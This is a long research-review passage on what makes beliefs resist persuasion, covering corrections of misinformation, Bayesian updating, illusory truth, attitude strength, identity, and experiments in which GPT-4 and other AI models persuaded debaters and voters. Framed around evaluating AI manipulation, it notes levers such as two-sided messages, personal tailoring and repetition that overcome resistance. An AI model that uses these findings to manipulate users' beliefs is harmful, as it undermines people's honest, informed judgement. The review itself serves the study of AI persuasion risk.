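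The ranking also depends heavily on a few coding decisions, which makes it fragile. The original dataset classifies two effects for false claims about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that causes cervical cancer, under environment instead of health. These effects are so large (10.07 and 4.67 standard deviations) that moving them would raise the simple average for health corrections from 0.26 to 0.53. In each of six other experiments, the dataset classifies the group that received a correction under health and a group that received a different message under environment. The later revision may have changed some of these entries.

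A better test would run the same procedure on several real claims in each domain, matched for familiarity and polarisation. Without matching, more studies would make the averages more precise but would not show why they differ.

### Correcting people and misleading them

Even a sound ranking of domains by how well corrections work would not show where people are easiest to mislead. In the notation above, misleading people moves belief from B₀ to B₁, and correcting them moves it from B₁ to B₂. A test of AI manipulation mainly measures the first change, while the meta-analyses measured the second. Dialogues in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories are also corrections, so their success is at best indirect evidence of an AI model's ability to deceive.

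The effects of misinformation and correction can be closely linked, because a correction has little to undo if the false claim changed few minds. In two experiments by Ecker and Rodricks (2020), false allegations about invented people had effects of 2.84 and 3.09 standard deviations, and corrections then had effects of 3.02 and 3.37. In an experiment by Andrews (2021) on conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines, the false claims had almost no effect (−0.03), and four kinds of correction had effects between −0.17 and 0.56. The smaller effects of the vaccine corrections don't by themselves show that beliefs about the vaccines were harder to correct, because participants had either resisted the misinformation or already heard it before the experiment.

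Prior exposure also complicates experiments on real-world claims. If a vaccine myth is well known, some people in the comparison group already believe it, so B₀ doesn't measure belief among people who have never heard it. An experiment could then find no persistence even though the myth remained widespread. Invented claims avoid this problem and are convenient for research, but they are poor stand-ins for beliefs that people have held for years.

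What people already believe can also make them more resistant to misinformation and less resistant to correction, or the reverse. A false report of deaths from a vaccine may shake someone who has good reasons to think it is safe, but a correction will fit with everything else they know, so they should be hard to mislead and easy to correct. Someone who has long distrusted vaccines should be easy to convince of the same report and hard to talk out of it. A high success rate for corrections in health could therefore mean that most people have sound background knowledge, which would make them harder to manipulate.

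Someone correcting misinformation honestly must stick to the facts, while a manipulator can invent evidence or an emergency. People may also trust the two differently, so a correction from a recognised medical body may succeed for reasons that would not help a chatbot spread a false rumour.

Evidence on how misinformation affects people gives no clear ranking of domains either. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs across domains, including science, but considerably smaller effects on attitudes and a small average effect on intentions. In one randomised trial they describe, five social media posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number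 of people in Britain and the United States who said they would definitely get vaccinated. They also say that backfire effects, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, are fairly rare.

Health studies often measure whether people plan to get vaccinated, while political studies often measure support for a party or policy, so differences between their results may come from the outcome measured as well as the domain.

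## Does knowing more about a subject make people harder to persuade?

Someone with good reasons to think a vaccine is safe should be hard to mislead about it. Whether knowledge protects beliefs in general is less clear, partly because researchers use "knowledge" to mean different things. Some measure what people know, others what people think they know, and others how sure people are of their opinions.

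### How certainty limits a shift

Suppose someone thinks that a drug helps about 30 patients in 100, and then reads a message claiming that it helps 70. How far their estimate should move depends on how sure they were and how much they trust the message. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives:

shift = (message value − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)

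The prior mean is the person's starting estimate (30), and the message value is the figure the message supports (70). Each variance is the square of a standard deviation (SD). The prior SD measures how unsure the person is of their own estimate, and the message SD measures how far from the truth they expect such a message to be.

| Reader | Prior SD | Message SD | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the estimate, trusts the message | 5 | 20 | 2.4 points |
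| Unsure of the estimate, trusts the message | 20 | 20 | 20 points |
| Unsure of the estimate, distrusts the message | 20 | 60 | 4 points |
| Sure of the estimate, distrusts the message | 5 | 60 | 0.3 points |

The reader in the top row, who is already sure, moves by 40 × 25 / (25 + 400), or about 2.4 points. An unsure reader who distrusts the message moves almost as little, but because of the distrust. Researchers who record only the shift can't tell these two readers apart. The difference matters because a more trusted speaker could move the unsure reader by 20 points but would still barely move the sure one.

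The formula also implies that each new message adds less. If the unsure, trusting reader sees three independent messages that all point to 70, their estimate rises by 20 points, then by 6.7, then by 3.3. The increases shrink both because the estimate is getting closer to 70 and because the reader is becoming more certain.

The formula has no separate term for knowledge. A crank with a prior SD of 5 is as hard to move as an expert with the same prior SD. Knowledge can also affect the message SD, because an expert is better placed to judge whether the evidence is good. If an expert with a prior SD of 10 checks the drug trial behind the message, finds it sound and gives the message an SD of only 5, the expert moves by 32 points, further than the unsure reader who took the message on trust. If the trial had been bad, the expert would have given the message a much larger SD and hardly moved. So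 in principle, knowledge makes people harder to persuade with bad evidence but can make them easier to persuade with good evidence.

All this describes how an impartial reader would update, and, as Druckman warned, a small shift alone can't show whether a reader was impartial.

### Who receives the message

The formula applies to people who have read the message, and outside a laboratory many people never do. The political scientist John Zaller built an account of public opinion around this point in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people who follow politics closely are more likely to come across a political message and understand it. They are also more likely to notice when it conflicts with their values, and so to reject it. A message changes someone's mind only if they both receive it and accept it:

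P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

Political awareness raises one of these probabilities and lowers the other, so moderately informed people can change their minds the most. The figures below are invented.

| Political awareness | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

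Which group is easiest to persuade depends on how far the message spreads. If coverage is heavy enough to reach 90% of the least aware people, 54% of the least aware change their minds, and they become the easiest group to persuade.

An experiment is an extreme case of heavy coverage because the researchers show everyone the message. We should therefore expect the least informed people to change their views most in experiments, even on topics where a real campaign would mostly persuade moderately informed people. This also applies to experiments in which every participant has to talk to a chatbot.

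Zaller argues that knowledge makes people harder to persuade by helping them recognize which messages conflict with their values. Well-informed people should therefore be quite open to a message that suits their values, whether or not it is true.

### What people can call to mind

Psychologists have studied how people use their knowledge when they receive a persuasive message. Wendy Wood, Nancy Rhodes and Michael Biek (1995) used the term *working knowledge* for the information about a subject that a person can easily recall. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to list their beliefs about the subject and their past actions related to it.

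People who can recall little about a topic seem to judge messages by superficial signs of quality, such as length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that long messages persuaded these people more than short ones did. People who could recall a moderate amount responded much like those who could recall a lot, so it may not take expertise to avoid being swayed by length.

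This result may help explain why making more claims seemed to give AI models their advantage over human persuaders. It would also fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that this advantage was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

Wood, Rhodes and Biek argued that working knowledge enables people to assess a message but doesn't motivate them to assess it fairly. Well-informed people tend to use what they know to defend their position when they have strong feelings about a subject, and tend to be more even-handed when their feelings are weaker.

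Pomerantz, Chaiken and Tordesillas (1995), in *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes*, similarly distinguished commitment to a position from embeddedness, the extent to which an attitude is linked to a person's self-image, values and knowledge. People who were more committed judged evidence more selectively, and their attitudes became more polarised. People with more embedded attitudes sought out more information and thought about it less selectively, though they remembered it more selectively. Because embeddedness combines knowledge with values and self-image, these results can't isolate the effect of knowledge, but they suggest that commitment makes people more closed-minded than knowledge does.

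### Two candidates whom voters knew unequally well

The best evidence that familiarity limits persuasion comes from the 2020 American presidential election. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had already found that campaign messages tend to work early in a partisan race but not close to election day, even when the messages are identical. Kalla gives two possible explanations in an interview with Grossmann (2022), *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*. The first, which he and Broockman call partisan intoxication, is that party loyalties strengthen as the election approaches and make voters resist unwelcome facts. The second is that voters know more about the candidates by then, so one more fact makes less difference.

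The 2020 election offered a way to separate these explanations. Voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been in the news daily for four years as president. If knowing more about a candidate made voters harder to persuade, messages about Biden should have moved them more than messages about Trump.

Broockman and Kalla ran survey experiments with close to 100,000 people. Some saw messages for or against Biden or Trump, and a comparison group saw none. Whether positive or negative, messages about Biden moved the vote margin by about 4 points, and messages about Trump moved it by about 1.5. Specific messages also worked better than vague ones, as the information account would predict. One of the most effective described what Biden had done about Ebola as vice president.

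Messages in favour of Biden persuaded Republicans as well as Democrats and independents, and they persuaded strong Republicans about as much as weak ones. This is hard to explain by partisan intoxication, the idea that party loyalty stops people from learning about the other side. If that were right, the messages should mainly have won back Democrats and independents.

Under the updating formula, the shift in belief is roughly proportional to the prior variance when messages are weak compared with what people already believe. If the messages about both candidates were equally credible and equally surprising, a ratio of 4 to 1.5 would mean that voters' uncertainty about Biden, measured as a standard deviation, was only about 1.6 times their uncertainty about Trump. Ordinary differences in familiarity could therefore produce large differences in persuasion.

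A comparison of two candidates is limited evidence. Trump was unusually well known, but he also provoked unusually strong feelings, and the messages about Biden may have been better. Kalla told Grossmann that the relative sizes of the effects matter more than the absolute ones, because participants answered immediately after reading. The timing of campaign effects offers some independent support. Broockman told The Ringer in 2024 that outreach can have big effects in August and much smaller ones by November, when voters have heard more from the media and the campaigns. Growing partisanship could also explain that pattern, so the comparison between the two candidates is more informative.

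### Debates on weakly and strongly held opinions

AI debates provide similar but much weaker evidence. In an experiment published in 2025 by Francesco Salvi and three colleagues, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms against another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents had basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The researchers sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them.

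Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* that GPT-4 with personal information did best overall. It raised the odds of a shift towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no such information. Its advantage was clearest on topics where people had weak opinions, and was smaller and not statistically significant where they had strong ones.

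This is limited evidence. The design had 12 groups (two kinds of opponent, with or without personal information, on three kinds of topic), with about 75 people in each. An effect that is significant for one kind of topic but not for another doesn't show that the two kinds differ, especially with groups that small. The study also compared GPT-4 with human debaters, so a small advantage for GPT-4 doesn't necessarily mean that people were hard to persuade.

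The original article reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the difference in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, and no longer treat it as significant. The experiment was too imprecise to settle its main comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, so it can hardly settle a comparison between thirds of the data.

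People often feel most strongly about topics they have heard a lot about, but strong opinions aren't the same as knowledge. Strength of feeling, familiarity and group loyalty tend to rise together, and this experiment did not separate them.

### Repeating what people know to be false

People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The updating formula implies that repetition should make little difference, because it adds no new evidence. The usual explanation for the effect is that people process a repeated statement more easily and mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth.

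In a typical experiment, people first rate how interesting some statements are, then judge a mix of old and new statements as true or false. Researchers long assumed that repetition mattered only when people didn't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this by including statements that participants already knew to be true or false. Repetition raised belief in these statements too, even when they contradicted what participants knew. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect* reports a similar result from 668 people who judged false claims about commonly known facts.

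Fazio and colleagues compared two accounts of how people reach these judgements. Let K be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that they rely on fluency, and G the chance that they guess "true" if they have nothing else to go on. For a false statement, the chance of answering "true" is then:

if people consult knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

if people rely on fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

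Suppose people have a 90% chance of knowing that a statement is false (K = 0.9) and a 50% chance of answering "true" when they guess (G = 0.5). Repetition makes the statement easier to process, which raises the chance that they rely on this fluency and answer "true" (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. If people consult their knowledge first, repetition raises the share who answer "true" from 5.5% to 6%. If they rely on fluency first, it raises the share from 14.5% to 24%. In this example, knowledge almost eliminates the effect of repetition only if people consult it first.

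Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first account fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. Its reanalysis of seven older datasets found that improved versions of the two accounts did about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people included falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone should have recognised them as false. Repetition still made people slightly more likely to call these true, but the standardised effect was smaller than for plausible falsehoods (0.17 compared with 0.25), and the knowledge-first account fitted the data much better.

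A second experiment in the same article, with 126 participants, gave less clear results. Participants saw a hint before each statement, and helpful hints made them much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Three experiments in *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2024) suggested that repetition makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood, as the fluency-first account implies, but they could not rule out the knowledge-first account.

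On either account, knowledge reduces the effect of repetition when a falsehood is blatant, but doesn't remove it. The effect is small, and calling a trivia statement true in a quiz is a much weaker commitment than acting on it.

People may also fail to use knowledge they have. When they judge how interesting a statement is, they have no reason to ask whether it is true. Repeating a claim can make it seem truer, but Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that this effect disappears when people focus on accuracy. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) likewise describes research suggesting that people can protect themselves by checking claims against their own knowledge, as a fact-checker would. Someone chatting casually with an AI model may be less well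 protected than the same person taking a test.

### When strong attitudes are easier to change

Psychologists group knowledge and certainty, among other qualities, under the term attitude strength. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue that this is only an umbrella term, because attitudes can both become strong and show their strength in many ways. Petty and colleagues also treat these qualities as distinct. In the traditional view, both knowledge and certainty should make people harder to persuade, because knowledge gives them the ability to argue back and certainty gives them the motivation.

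Confident people are usually harder to persuade, but Petty and colleagues describe several experiments in which this pattern reversed. In one, the researchers made some students feel confident and others doubtful by having them recall times when they had felt that way. The students then read strong arguments for changing a university policy. The confident students were normally less persuaded than the doubtful ones, but they were more persuaded when the researchers said that the message was designed to promote confidence. Confident people may usually see little reason to read an argument closely, but may do so when the message seems to suit them.

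Two-sided messages, which acknowledge a good point on the reader's side before arguing for the other, can have a similar effect. People with stronger attitudes were less open to one-sided messages than people with weaker attitudes, but more open to two-sided ones. This held for heated subjects and also for dental hygiene, where the researchers measured strength as certainty. The concession had to be a strong argument, because a weak one worked no better than none. These studies mainly measured how open people felt to the other side, though in at least one, people who felt more open also moved further towards the message's position.

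Certainty can even make an attitude easier to change. In another experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, raising people's certainty made them more resistant to persuasion if they were clearly for or against something, but less resistant if they had mixed feelings. Their explanation is that people with mixed feelings became more certain that they were conflicted.

These reversals mean that how resistant a topic appears can depend on the style of the message. When people are sure of their views, a one-sided text might fail where a persuader who starts by conceding a point might do well. An AI model in conversation, unlike a leaflet, can find out why someone holds a view and adjust its approach. Tests that use only one kind of message may therefore exaggerate how well strong attitudes protect people against persuasion.

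### Knowledge, the feeling of knowledge, and certainty

*Actual knowledge* is what people can correctly recall or recognise about a subject. *Felt knowledge* is how well informed they think they are. *Certainty* is how sure they are that their opinion is right. Tormala and Petty (2007) note in *Contextual contrast and perceived knowledge* that measures of actual and felt knowledge tend to correlate very weakly.

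Tormala and Petty also showed that feeling knowledgeable about something can make people easier to persuade. In the first of their four experiments, 44 students read the same favourable description of an invented department store, Brown's, after reading either a long or a short description of another store. The description of Brown's seemed more detailed to students who had read the short one first. On nine-point scales, they rated their knowledge of Brown's at 5.6, against 4.2 in the other group, and their liking for it at 6.7, against 5.5.

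The students who felt better informed also remembered slightly more about Brown's, so actual knowledge may have contributed to the result. But both groups had received the same information, and the difference in how informed they felt statistically accounted for most of the difference in liking. A message that makes people feel well informed may therefore persuade them more than its content warrants.

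Persuasion can also create the feeling of prior knowledge. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes research in which repeating a claim led people to think they had known it before the study. They could then report being well informed about a subject only because a persuader had just repeated claims about it. Researchers who want to predict resistance from how knowledgeable people feel should at least measure that feeling before presenting the message.

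Certainty is more directly linked to resistance, since it corresponds to the prior SD in the updating formula. But people can become certain for poor reasons. Petty and colleagues describe a study in which students read a message about a university internet policy and then took a quiz that the researchers had made very easy or very hard. The researchers told them that their score reflected how much they had thought about the message. Students who took the easy quiz became more certain of their attitudes and more willing to act on them, although they had thought about the message no more than the others.

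Of certainty, felt knowledge and actual knowledge, only actual knowledge gives people a way to reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones. It has to bear on the claim in question, and people have to bring it to mind and want to use it fairly. Certainty is probably the best predictor of whether a belief will resist change, but it protects false beliefs as well as true ones, including any that a manipulator instilled first. Felt knowledge offers little protection of its own and mostly helps whichever side produced it.

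This suggests a better test than asking whether informed people change their views less. Researchers could quiz participants on the topic, ask them for a best estimate and a range, and then give some of them sound arguments and others misleading ones. If knowledge protects people from manipulation, sound arguments should be more persuasive than misleading ones by a wider margin among those who did well on the quiz. If knowledge only makes people stubborn, those who did well should be less swayed by both.

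The quiz would have to test knowledge of the specific topic, not just the domain. A person who has managed diabetes for years may know a lot about insulin and nothing about a new dietary supplement. Knowledge could make a whole domain such as health or finance more resistant only if people knew a lot about most of its topics. Researchers who chose mainly familiar topics from one domain and obscure topics from another would find a difference in resistance even if the two domains were otherwise alike.

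## Do identity and moral conviction protect beliefs from argument?

People who know a lot about gun control or abortion often belong to a party or church that has taken a position on the issue. When they resist an argument, they may be using what they know or defending a belief that their group expects them to hold. If they are using what they know, they should at least be open to good arguments, whereas a motive to protect their identity should lead them to reject even good arguments for conclusions they dislike.

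### Why a mistaken belief can be cheap

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, makes a strong case that identity protects beliefs from argument. He argues that a belief about a disputed fact can become a sign of group membership. Members who disagree risk looking stupid or untrustworthy to people whose support they need, so they are unconsciously motivated to resist evidence against the group's position, a process called identity-protective reasoning.

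Being wrong about climate change does a person almost no harm, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. Suppose a bad climate policy would cost someone $1 million, and their opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding the policy. The expected cost of a mistaken opinion is then 10 cents. If giving up their group's mistaken position brings a 1% chance of losing friendships worth $5,000 to them, the expected cost of being right is $50.

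If this argument is right, domains should differ in how strongly beliefs resist persuasion. People who are wrong about their own medicine or pension suffer the consequences themselves, so they should care more about accuracy in most of health and finance than in politics. The exceptions should be health topics on which groups have taken sides, such as vaccinating schoolgirls against HPV, one of Kahan's examples. But people don't resist persuasion just because being wrong wouldn't hurt them. On a political topic where no group has a position, they may be easy to persuade because they also lose nothing by changing their minds.

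Kahan also predicted that careful thinkers would be more biased, because they are better at finding fault with unwelcome evidence. He gave 1,750 American adults a three-question test of whether they stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well. He then told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher, told others that people who reject it do, and asked whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. Participants rated the test more favorably when told that their own side scored higher, and the highest scorers showed this bias most.

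Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, found a similar pattern with numbers. Some participants saw a table of results for a skin cream, and others saw the same figures presented as the effects of a handgun ban. Participants who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately than others, but they disagreed more along political lines about the gun table than less numerate participants did.

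Critics dispute both the interpretation and the finding. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that Kahan's own explanation involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning. Numerate people may check the figures more carefully when a first glance suggests an unwelcome answer. This makes their effort selective but doesn't distort the evidence. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American probability sample.

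### When an attitude becomes a moral conviction

A belief can also become part of a person's identity without being tied to a group. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) define a moral conviction as an attitude that a person sees as reflecting their core beliefs about right and wrong. They contrast it with preferences, such as a taste in music, and conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. People tend to treat their moral convictions as facts that hold everywhere. Across 21 issues, the strength of moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with seeing one's position as objectively true and at 0.44 with seeing it as universally valid.

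Skitka and colleagues ask people how far an attitude reflects their moral beliefs, instead of deciding in advance which issues are moral. The answers vary within a single topic. One person may hold a view on abortion out of moral conviction, another because their church teaches it, and a third because they want a safeguard against unwanted pregnancy. Answers also change over time, as they have for smoking, which many people once saw as a matter of taste. So no domain is moral in itself, and how moralised a domain looks depends on who is studied and when.

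Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite several studies in which people who saw their attitudes as based more on morality changed them less after hearing persuasive arguments. The pattern seems to hold after accounting for other signs of a strong attitude. Still, people who moralise an issue may differ from others in ways that researchers didn't measure, and those differences might explain the pattern.

Andrew Luttrell, Richard Petty and two colleagues got around this in 2016 by leading people to see their own attitudes as moral. In one experiment, described in Ohio State News' *To strengthen an opinion simply say it is based on morality*, 183 students read an essay in favour of a new university policy, and the researchers then told some of them that their views were based on morality. These students' attitudes were more closely related to what they were willing to do about the policy. In two further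 experiments, people led to see their attitude as moral changed it less after a persuasive message than people told that theirs had a non-moral basis. A label can't add knowledge or counterarguments, so this is good evidence that moral conviction causes some resistance by itself, although a label given in a laboratory is very different from a conviction someone has held for decades.

Moral conviction and group identity can conflict. Identity-protective reasoning should make people follow their group, but Skitka and colleagues describe moral convictions as comparatively immune to the influence of peers and authorities. If a party leader switched sides on abortion, loyal members might switch too, while those with moral convictions about it might not. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of resistance if they sort people only by party.

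### Values and personal stakes

Caring about a subject can make people either harder or easier to persuade, depending on why they care. Johnson and Eagly's (1989) meta-analysis of 38 studies, *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, distinguishes three kinds of involvement: an issue may bear on people's lasting values, their chances of getting something they want, or the impression they make on others. In a typical study of the second kind, researchers told some students that a new exam would start next year at their own university, and told others that it would start at a distant one.

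The table shows the difference in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means the highly involved people were persuaded less.

| What the issue touches | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Personal outcomes | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression on others | −0.17 | −0.17 |

People with a personal stake responded more to the quality of the argument. People whose values were at stake were less persuaded by both strong and weak arguments, by 0.48 standard deviations on average, though the difference was smaller for strong arguments. If these results carry over, personal stakes should make people more responsive to argument quality in health and finance, while values should make them harder to persuade about politics. This would only partly protect them from manipulation, because "strong" in these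 studies meant convincing to readers, and readers can be convinced by a false argument.

The comparison between values and personal outcomes has a serious weakness, however, because the two sets of studies also differed in how much participants knew about the issue. Participants knew a lot about it in nine of the 15 studies of values, but in none of the 20 studies of outcomes. Nearly all the studies of values used social policies, whereas most of the studies of outcomes used university rules that students had probably never thought about. Ten of the 15 studies of values also sorted people by their existing views, so the more involved participants may have had more counterarguments ready. Johnson and Eagly doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the studies varied involvement in several ways, and each would have to have been skewed by a different hidden cause. But two of the three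 most extreme results came from studies that compared different issues, which makes it especially hard to rule out knowledge as the cause. Without those three results, the average effect shrinks from −0.48 to −0.32.

The results for personal stakes are less secure than they look in the table. Almost all came from one group of researchers with links to Ohio State University, and other researchers found effects near zero. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, found that personal stakes made people more sensitive to argument quality only if they knew little about the subject.

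A direct comparison of political and non-political beliefs has the same problem with knowledge. Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, scanned the brains of 40 committed liberals while they read arguments against their firm beliefs. Each person saw eight political statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and eight non-political ones, such as that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. Five counterarguments of one or two sentences followed each statement. Everyone had rated their belief in every statement 6 or 7 out of 7 beforehand. Their belief then fell by 1.28 points on the non-political statements but only 0.31 on the political ones.

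This is one of the more striking results in favour of identity, because the gap is large and the starting ratings were almost equal. But equal ratings can rest on very different grounds. Few people have heard a case against Edison, whereas a politically active liberal has heard many against abortion. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have known more about the political issues and had replies ready. They also note that the political statements mostly recommended policies while the others mostly stated facts, and that the non-political arguments may have been better. The study included only 40 liberals from around one city, so it can't show how conservatives or less committed people would react.

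### Paying people to be accurate

If people keep mistaken political beliefs because being wrong has little consequence for them, paying them to be right should reduce the mistakes. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). They asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually give different answers, and paid some of them small sums for correct answers. Payment cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When people could also earn money by admitting that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. In the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that small payments roughly halved partisan differences in answers about the state of the economy.

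These results support Kahan's point about incentives, since a dollar or two was enough to make accuracy worthwhile. They fit less well with the idea that loyalty distorts what people believe, because paying people as they answer can't give them facts they have rejected. Many participants had apparently been answering to show support for their side or guessing in its favour, and their response to being paid for "don't know" suggests that much of this was guessing. Some may also have given the answer they expected the researchers to mark as correct, so the paid answers aren't a perfect measure of belief either.

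Most persuasion experiments don't pay participants for accurate answers. If people answer out of party loyalty both before and after reading a message, researchers will record resistance even if the message changed what they privately think. Researchers can detect this by paying for accuracy, but only on questions with a right answer, so the method doesn't help measure support for a policy.

### From backfire to party cues

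The identity account's most dramatic prediction is that an unwelcome correction will strengthen the belief it attacks. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 American invasion. Some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The experiment had only 130 participants. When Nyhan and Reifler changed the wording in a second study, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, although a correction about tax cuts did.

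In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. They chose polarised issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that caused it. Even the liberals in the brain-scanning study moved slightly towards the arguments against their political beliefs. So identity rarely reverses the effect of evidence, but it could still reduce it.

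Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested for such a reduction in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023). They showed 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The logic of the test fits in one equation:

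attitude = a + m × message + c × cue + k × message × cue

Here "message" is 1 if someone read the arguments and 0 if not, and "cue" is 1 if they learned the leader's position and 0 if not. Suppose the message raises support by 4 points (m = 4) and the cue lowers it by 6 (c = −6). If people treat the two as separate pieces of information, k is zero and support falls by 2 points when they see both. If loyalty makes them ignore the message once they learn that their leader disagrees, k is −4 and support falls by 6 points.

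Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found no sign that k was meaningfully below zero. The cues moved opinion, often by more than the arguments did, but people responded to the arguments about as much as they would have without the cues. Party loyalty can therefore decide where someone ends up on an issue without making them unresponsive to arguments about it. A researcher who looked only at final opinions would easily confuse the influence of party loyalty with resistance to argument. The test is limited because many participants probably already knew their leader's position on some issues, so the cue may have added little to the pressure they felt.

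### Why a small shift does not reveal a motive

Members of different parties also differ in what they already believe and in whom they trust. Suppose two people each think there is a 30% chance that a minister took a bribe, and both read a newspaper report that the minister did. The first thinks the paper gets such stories right 90% of the time, and the second thinks 60%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by 9 for the first reader (0.9 / 0.1) and by 1.5 for the second (0.6 / 0.4), so the first reader's belief rises to 79% and the second's only to 39%. Neither reader is protecting their identity, but if the second belongs to the minister's party, the difference looks exactly like identity-protective reasoning.

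Controlling for people's starting beliefs doesn't solve this, because both readers started at 30%. Trust can also follow from earlier beliefs, since people have some reason to doubt a source that contradicts something they have good reason to believe. Kahan's experiment with the reasoning test is open to this objection. Someone who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason, apart from loyalty, to doubt a test on which sceptics score as open-minded.

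A cleaner test would change only the motive. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* by giving people new identities. As the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, Americans took a sham personality test that assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, including some that flattered one country, such as the claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the assignment was random, the teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

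The researchers distinguished how well each person could tell true statements from false ones from how much evidence that person required before accepting a statement. Suppose true statements score 0.5 on average for how true they feel and false ones score −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who accepts every statement scoring above 0 accepts 69% of the true statements and 31% of the false ones. If they lower the threshold to −0.2 for flattering statements, they accept 76% of the true ones and 38% of the false ones. They can still tell true from false equally well, but they require less evidence when a statement is flattering.

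Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants set a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their team. This is hard to explain without a motive, and if a sham quiz can create one, lifelong party loyalty presumably can too. But participants were judging trivia they knew little about and had no reason to care about. The results don't show how large the bias would be when people have firm beliefs, or whether it would make them reject a detailed argument.

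Evidence about real parties is more mixed. *The partisan penalty* reports four studies with 4,406 people, in which partisans rated the other party's reasons as weaker even when they agreed with the conclusion. When the researchers swapped the party labels on a reason, the ratings reversed. Disagreement with the conclusion can't explain this, but distrust of the other party can. The studies measured how people rated reasons, not whether they changed their minds.

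*Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* varied the logic of climate arguments and the side they supported, in three studies with 3,000 people. People's prior beliefs about the climate influenced their judgements of the arguments most, while party and logic had smaller effects. When the arguments appeared in a hostile partisan exchange, which should have made identity matter more, people relied less on their prior beliefs and rated arguments for their own view lower. Partisan bias did not increase.

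### AI conversations about candidates

Elections are a hard test because few opinions are as closely linked to party as the choice of a national leader. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for candidates in conversations with voters before elections in three countries. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models also had large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

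This order fits the identity account, with a bitter presidential race at one end and a measure that belonged to neither party at the other. But differences in familiarity would produce almost the same order, since Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years and most Massachusetts voters had probably heard little about the psychedelics measure. Familiarity is a plausible explanation here because in the 2020 experiments on Biden and Trump, messages about the less familiar candidate worked better, even on strong Republicans. The countries also differ in their party systems and candidates, so the gap between the United States and the other two can't be attributed to any one cause.

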